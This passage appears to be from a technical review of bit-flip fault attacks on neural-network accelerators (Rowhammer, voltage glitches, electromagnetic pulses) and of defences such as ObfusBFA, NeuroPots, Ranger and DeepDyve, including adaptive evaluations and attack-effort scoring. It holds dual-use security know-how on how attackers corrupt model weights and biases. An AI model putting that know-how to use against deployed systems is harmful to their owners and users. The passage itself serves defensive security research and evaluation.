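| Software access | DeepHammer, by Rowhammer | CoarseHammer, by Rowhammer; DeepStrike, by voltage |
| Physical access | LATCH, by electromagnetic pulse or voltage | Kučerák and colleagues, by electromagnetic pulse |

Physical access doesn't guarantee finer control over bits. In DeepHammer, Yao and colleagues flipped chosen bits of stored weights just by running a program on the victim's machine. Kučerák and colleagues had the accelerator on a bench with its casing off, but couldn't tell whether they had hit a weight.

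## Which attacker a defence should be built for

A defence against bit flips takes away something the attacker needs, such as knowledge of which bits are important or the ability to flip them. It does little against an attacker who doesn't need it. Two defences that both stop the standard gradient search can therefore perform very differently against someone who flips biases at random or induces faults with a coil held over the chip.

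### Moving the weights

*ObfusBFA* tries to turn carefully chosen bit flips into random ones. It uses gradients to list the weights an attacker would most like to hit, then inserts dummy neurons, whose weights are all zero, and dummy layers, which pass their input on unchanged. These additions move the network's real weights to new addresses without changing its outputs. The defence also pads the program code with instructions that do nothing, for the same reason. The layout changes at random each time the model loads, so an attacker who has studied the original file no longer knows which addresses to target.

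On ResNet-20, this added 6.6% to the running time and barely changed accuracy. Ten flips that reduced an unprotected ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.8% to 0.1% had no measurable effect on the protected one. Code is a good candidate for the same treatment because so little of it is vulnerable. Reversing each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a common mathematics library lowered ResNet-50's accuracy in only 85 cases and crashed or stalled the program in another 148.

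All of this depends on random flips doing little harm, which is a fair assumption for 8-bit weights but a poor one for floating-point networks. A random layout also doesn't protect against an electromagnetic pulse that corrupts millions of bits, because such an attack doesn't depend on hitting a particular weight.

An attacker might also work out the new layout. *ObfusBFA* suggests changing it regularly, for example every ten minutes, and argues that flipping the bits takes much longer. But the paper gives the flipping time as several hours in one place and dozens of seconds in another. If the shorter figure is right, an attacker who recovers the layout soon after a change still has most of the ten minutes to flip the bits.

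Owners can also hide the whole model in a *trusted execution environment*, a part of the processor that other software can't read. *Confidential Machine Learning Computation in Untrusted Environments* (Duy, Noh and colleagues, 2021) surveys more than 140 works on this and related protections, and describes many side channels that still leak information from these environments. The survey is about secrecy, which doesn't stop faults. *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks, Really?* (Breier and Hou, 2022) cites voltage-glitch attacks that broke the protected environments of Intel and AMD processors with a circuit board costing about $30, although the attackers needed deep knowledge of the processors.

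### Guarding the bits a gradient search would choose

Some defences save effort by protecting only the bits a search is likely to pick. RADAR keeps a 2-bit checksum for each group of weights, designed to catch changes in their top bits. HASHTAG checks only the layers a gradient ranking marks as vulnerable. NeuroPots plants decoy neurons that attract a gradient search, monitors them with checksums, and restores damaged weights from a protected copy. According to figures *ObfusBFA* takes from the original papers, NeuroPots stopped 93.3% of the attack but increased running time by 9.7% and reduced accuracy by about 1%.

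Abumandour and colleagues point out that most defences against bit flips in parameters protect only the weights, and that one of them leaves out the biases because its designers thought them too small for Rowhammer to hit. CoarseHammer's attacker flips random bits in the biases, and so has no reason to touch the protected weights.

GBFA picks weights at random, so it would hit decoys only by chance. If decoys made up 1% of a layer's weights, an efficient attack with 22 flips would hit at least one about 20% of the time, so the decoys would usually miss it. A crude attack with 9,171 flips would almost certainly hit a decoy and be revealed.

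Storing each weight as a single bit makes the gradient search much harder. Abumandour and colleagues cite a test on ResNet-20 in which this raised the average number of bit flips needed from 28 to 541. According to figures collected in *ObfusBFA*, the method lowers accuracy by 2 to 4%. But it doesn't change the biases and other high-precision parameters, because reducing them to one bit would damage the network too much, so CoarseHammer's targets remain vulnerable.

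Kummer and colleagues designed Crossfire to protect graph networks from bit flips when they knew of no other defence that did so. They first adapted hashing and decoy methods from image classifiers and found that neither was good enough alone. Crossfire combines the two and adds a step that corrects individual bits in weights that lie outside the expected distribution. It aims to restore the network to its exact state before the attack and to verify the result, so that the owner would not need to test the network again on data. It needs no retraining or labelled examples.

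Kummer and colleagues tested Crossfire against attacks of up to 55 flips. GBFA's attacks on the last layers of GCN and GAT on Cora are within that range, at 22 and 46 flips, but its attacks on first layers can take thousands. Crossfire's hashes could still detect a GBFA flip that missed every decoy. The flip should be easiest to repair when it has made the weight enormous, and harder when it changes only the sign and the new value looks normal.

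### Limiting or noticing the damage

Other defences limit the effects of bit flips, regardless of how the attacker chose the bits. Ranger, for example, records the largest value that each activation layer produces on part of the training data and clips anything larger during inference. This should help a floating-point network when one flip has turned a weight into 10^38.

Abumandour and colleagues added Ranger to six 8-bit classifiers, five for images and one for speech, and repeated their attack with the same flips. The attack's success rate didn't change on any of them. Integer inference already clips each layer's output to the 8-bit range, and in 91% of the activation layers Ranger's limits were the two ends of that range. A damaged bias pushes a whole channel to one end, which is still within the limits. Stricter limits for each channel reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 89.8%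 to 66.5%, but the attack still succeeded in at least 96.8% of runs on the other five networks.

DeepDyve runs a smaller checker network beside the main one and repeats the main network's inference whenever the two disagree. *ObfusBFA* reports that DeepDyve adds 9.1% more computation on CIFAR-10. Repeating the inference works if the fault was brief, as with a single clock glitch, but not if a stored weight or bias is wrong, because the second run uses the same wrong value.

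Abumandour and colleagues tested DeepDyve with a checker half the size of the main network and made 20 flips in each. DeepDyve's designers had assumed that the checker would stay intact, but an attacker who can find the main network's biases can find the checker's in the same way. DeepDyve flagged 9% of inputs before the attack and over 96% after it, but could not restore the correct answers. The flags are still useful because a system that responded by reloading both networks from a clean copy would recover, at least until the attacker attacked again.

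A checksum over all the parameters would catch both CoarseHammer's flips and those chosen by a gradient search, but only if the system checks often enough. Many systems check a model when they load it. On the Neural Compute Stick, pulses fired at the idle device after loading caused lasting collapses, which a load-time check would have missed. The stick's software also gives the host computer no way to read the weights back and check them.

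Kučerák and colleagues therefore suggest that the host regularly classify a few reference images and reload the model if an answer changes. They didn't measure how often this would work, but their recordings allow an estimate. In the 12 collapses where the network gave every image the same label, it agreed with the healthy network about as often as guessing would, so a single image would nearly always reveal the damage. In the other 10, the two agreed on about 23% of images, so one reference image would miss the collapse that often. Three would miss it about 1% of the time if the errors on different images are independent.

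Reference images are much less likely to catch small losses of accuracy, and would usually miss a backdoor that affects only images with a certain patch. For the small losses, Kučerák and colleagues suggest running the network on more than one accelerator. Comparing the outputs of two can reveal a disagreement, and adding a third allows a majority vote to settle it, but the owner has to pay for the extra accelerators. Hangs are the easiest failure to handle, because a timer can detect them and restart the device.

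### Correcting or preventing the fault

Error-correcting memory can usually repair one wrong bit in each protected word and sometimes detect two, so it works well against attacks that scatter a few flips across the memory but badly against electromagnetic pulses. In the memory-chip experiment by Breier and colleagues, a pulse changed at least 6% of the bits in a segment but only about 15% of the bytes, so a damaged byte had on average three or more wrong bits.

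Error correction can also leave a network vulnerable. Abumandour and colleagues mention a method that builds error correction into a network's stored weights but leaves the 32-bit biases unprotected. They also note that researchers have caused Rowhammer flips in error-correcting memory.

Separating the memory of different programs stops Rowhammer attacks between them, whatever the attackers know about the network. One such system, Citadel, uses 7.2% more memory on average. Abumandour and colleagues expect it to stop CoarseHammer too. It would not stop an attacker with a coil, who doesn't need to run a program on the victim's machine.

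Device makers can add sensors against physical attackers. Breier and Hou describe detectors for sudden changes in the electromagnetic field, and light sensors or wire meshes that react when someone opens the chip's package. An attacker with a coil can leave the package closed, so a mesh wouldn't detect the attack. Breier and Hou also argue that attackers with enough resources can overcome any particular countermeasure. For example, researchers defeated a duplicated circuit by using two lasers to cause the same fault in both copies.

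Shielding, power filtering and on-chip error correction usually have to be built into the hardware from the start. Kučerák and colleagues leave them out because a company that buys a finished accelerator can't add them by changing its software.

### What hiding memory traffic would do to GBFA

GBFA uses memory traffic to infer which layer is running, so hiding the traffic would prevent its first step. To hide it, the accelerator would have to disguise the addresses and timing of its reads and writes as well as encrypt the data.

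This would hurt GBFA's most efficient attacks. In GCN on Cora, for example, the attack flipped 22 bits in a last layer that holds only 224 of the network's 93,984 weights. An attacker who couldn't tell the layers apart and chose weights from the whole network at random would need about 9,200 flips to land 22 in the last layer. (The other flips would do damage too, so the attacker might not need that many.)

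If a defence hides the traffic, the attacker might still get the same information elsewhere. Many networks follow a published design, and power use can also show when a layer runs. An attacker whose gradients come from a model they have already extracted knows the architecture before looking at any traffic. Hiding the traffic also doesn't protect the weights from faults, and someone who fires a pulse at an idle accelerator doesn't need to know which layer will run next.

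### Testing against an attacker who knows the defence

In an *adaptive evaluation*, the attacker knows how the defence works and changes the attack to suit it. The attacker lacks only the defence's secrets, such as a key or the random numbers that determine a memory layout.

*ObfusBFA* tests an attacker who knows that the defence moves the weights but not how far, and so flips a range of bits around each old position. The table gives the accuracy of protected networks.

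| Network | No attack | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack (lowest result) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 85.4% | 82.5% | 76.1% |
| ResNet-32 | 84.4% | 82.0% | 75.1% |
| ResNet-34 | 85.7% | 83.6% | 81.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 75.9% | 74.4% |
| VGG-16 | 84.3% | 84.4% | 80.2% |

The two smallest ResNets each lost about nine points of accuracy, so the paper's claim of no significant drop is too strong for them. The defence still did well, because without it the ordinary attack reduced both networks to below 12%. In a similar test on program code, accuracy never fell, but crashes and timeouts became more common, which would be enough for an attacker who only wants to stop the service.

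The test's weakness is that the attacker keeps the old list of targets. An attacker could instead choose parameters where almost any flip does damage, though *ObfusBFA* argues that flipping more bits is the only option. Abumandour and colleagues argue that CoarseHammer gets around the defence in this way, and they may be right, but they didn't test it. Their attack on a real computer predicts where the biases will be from the shapes of the network's layers, and random dummy neurons would change those shapes. CoarseHammer would probably still work against the defence if the attacker could place faults freely, but it might not on a real machine.

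A defence can also be tested without the attacker described in its threat model. *AFarePart* includes attackers who use voltage glitches and electromagnetic pulses to cause chosen errors, but its experiments flip the lowest four bits of 16-bit numbers at random. Flipping all four changes a number by at most 15 steps, while flipping the top bit changes it by 32,768. The paper reports up to 27.7% better fault resilience, which is reasonable evidence that the defence helps against electrical noise but very weak evidence that it helps against an attacker who can choose which bit to flip.

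### Scoring an attack by the effort it takes

Smart-card certification describes an attacker more carefully than the labels "white-box" and "gray-box" do. Under the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), testing laboratories give an attack separate scores for the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, access and equipment it requires, then add up the points. They also score the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of repeating it, which matters for faults because finding the attack is often the hard part.

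ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, publishes its own edition of *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards*, whose stated aim is to express the total effort that a successful attack requires. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry standards body, presents the same method for rating attacks in its work on evaluating software.

GBFA's threat model fills in only part of such a form.

| Heading | What the threat model states | What an evaluator would still need to know |
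|---|---|---|
| Time | nothing | how long it takes to train the layer predictor, obtain the gradients and place each fault |
| Expertise | nothing | whether one person can probe a memory bus, analyse a network and inject precise faults |
| Knowledge of the target | none of the model at first, but gradients and test data | where the gradients and bit values come from, and how well the attacker knows the chip |
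| Access | physical access to the accelerator | how many devices the attacker has, for how long, and whether they can reload the model |
| Equipment | nothing | which tools can read the memory traffic and flip one chosen bit |

Equipment alone could greatly change the result. Breier and Hou estimate that a laser setup costs around $100,000, but cite one that researchers built for less than $500. They estimate that a full electromagnetic-pulse setup costs about $30,000, and mention a commercial pulse generator that sells for about $3,300. The cheaper tools may not be precise enough for GBFA's single-bit faults.

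This scheme has no separate category for gradients, so an evaluator would have to score the work the attacker did to obtain them, a step that GBFA's threat model leaves out. Gradients from a downloaded public model would add very little to the score. If the attacker first had to extract the weights from a GPU's radiation, as in the attack that took ten days of recording, the score would rise for time, expertise and equipment.

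The point values may not suit accelerators, though the headings carry over more easily. ENISA limits the method to smart cards and similar devices, and a server GPU differs from a bank card in price, size and who can get hold of one.

### Worst-case tests and the actual deployment

The usual reason for testing against the worst case is that an attacker who knows everything about the model can do at least as much damage as a less informed one with the same faults. For hardware, another reason is that equipment is getting cheaper. A laser attack that looks too expensive when a company designs a chip may become affordable before the last device goes out of use, and the company can't add a sensor to chips it has already sold. Chip designers also often don't know where their customers will use the product. Breier and Hou call laser fault injection the de facto standard in laboratories that certify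 security-critical parts, because it is often useful to assume a capable and highly motivated attacker.

However, all these defences take time, power or space, so Breier and Hou also recommend assessing the risk before choosing one. PSA Certified (2024), a certification programme for chips in connected devices, has several levels so that makers can match security to the use. It is for devices that need protection against software attacks able to spread to many units, and its laboratories test for a fixed time.

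Where an accelerator is deployed can change which defence is most useful. A GPU in a locked data centre may run programs from strangers, so separating their memory is more useful than a mesh in the chip's package. A roadside camera may run only its owner's software, but anyone with a ladder can reach it, so reference images and physical sensors make more sense. The choice also depends on how much error the owner can tolerate. Kučerák and colleagues consider redundant accelerators justified where a safety standard sets a hard limit on silent errors, whereas a few percent of small, undetected errors might be acceptable in a less critical system.

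A designer can combine the two approaches by treating the attacker's knowledge and access separately. If the attacker is assumed to know the model and the defence, the main effect is a harder test, and a leak could make that assumption true at any time. Defending against a laser, however, may require a different chip. It seems sensible to give the test attacker full knowledge in every case, and to base their access and the faults they can cause on the deployment.

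The list of faults needs more care than the description of the attacker's knowledge, because a test limited to flips in 8-bit weights would miss CoarseHammer. If strangers can handle a device that contains a graph-network accelerator, the first physical test should probably be a pulse that corrupts many bits at once. Researchers have already ruined a working accelerator's output with such a pulse, but nobody has yet shown GBFA's targeted single-bit flips on a working accelerator.
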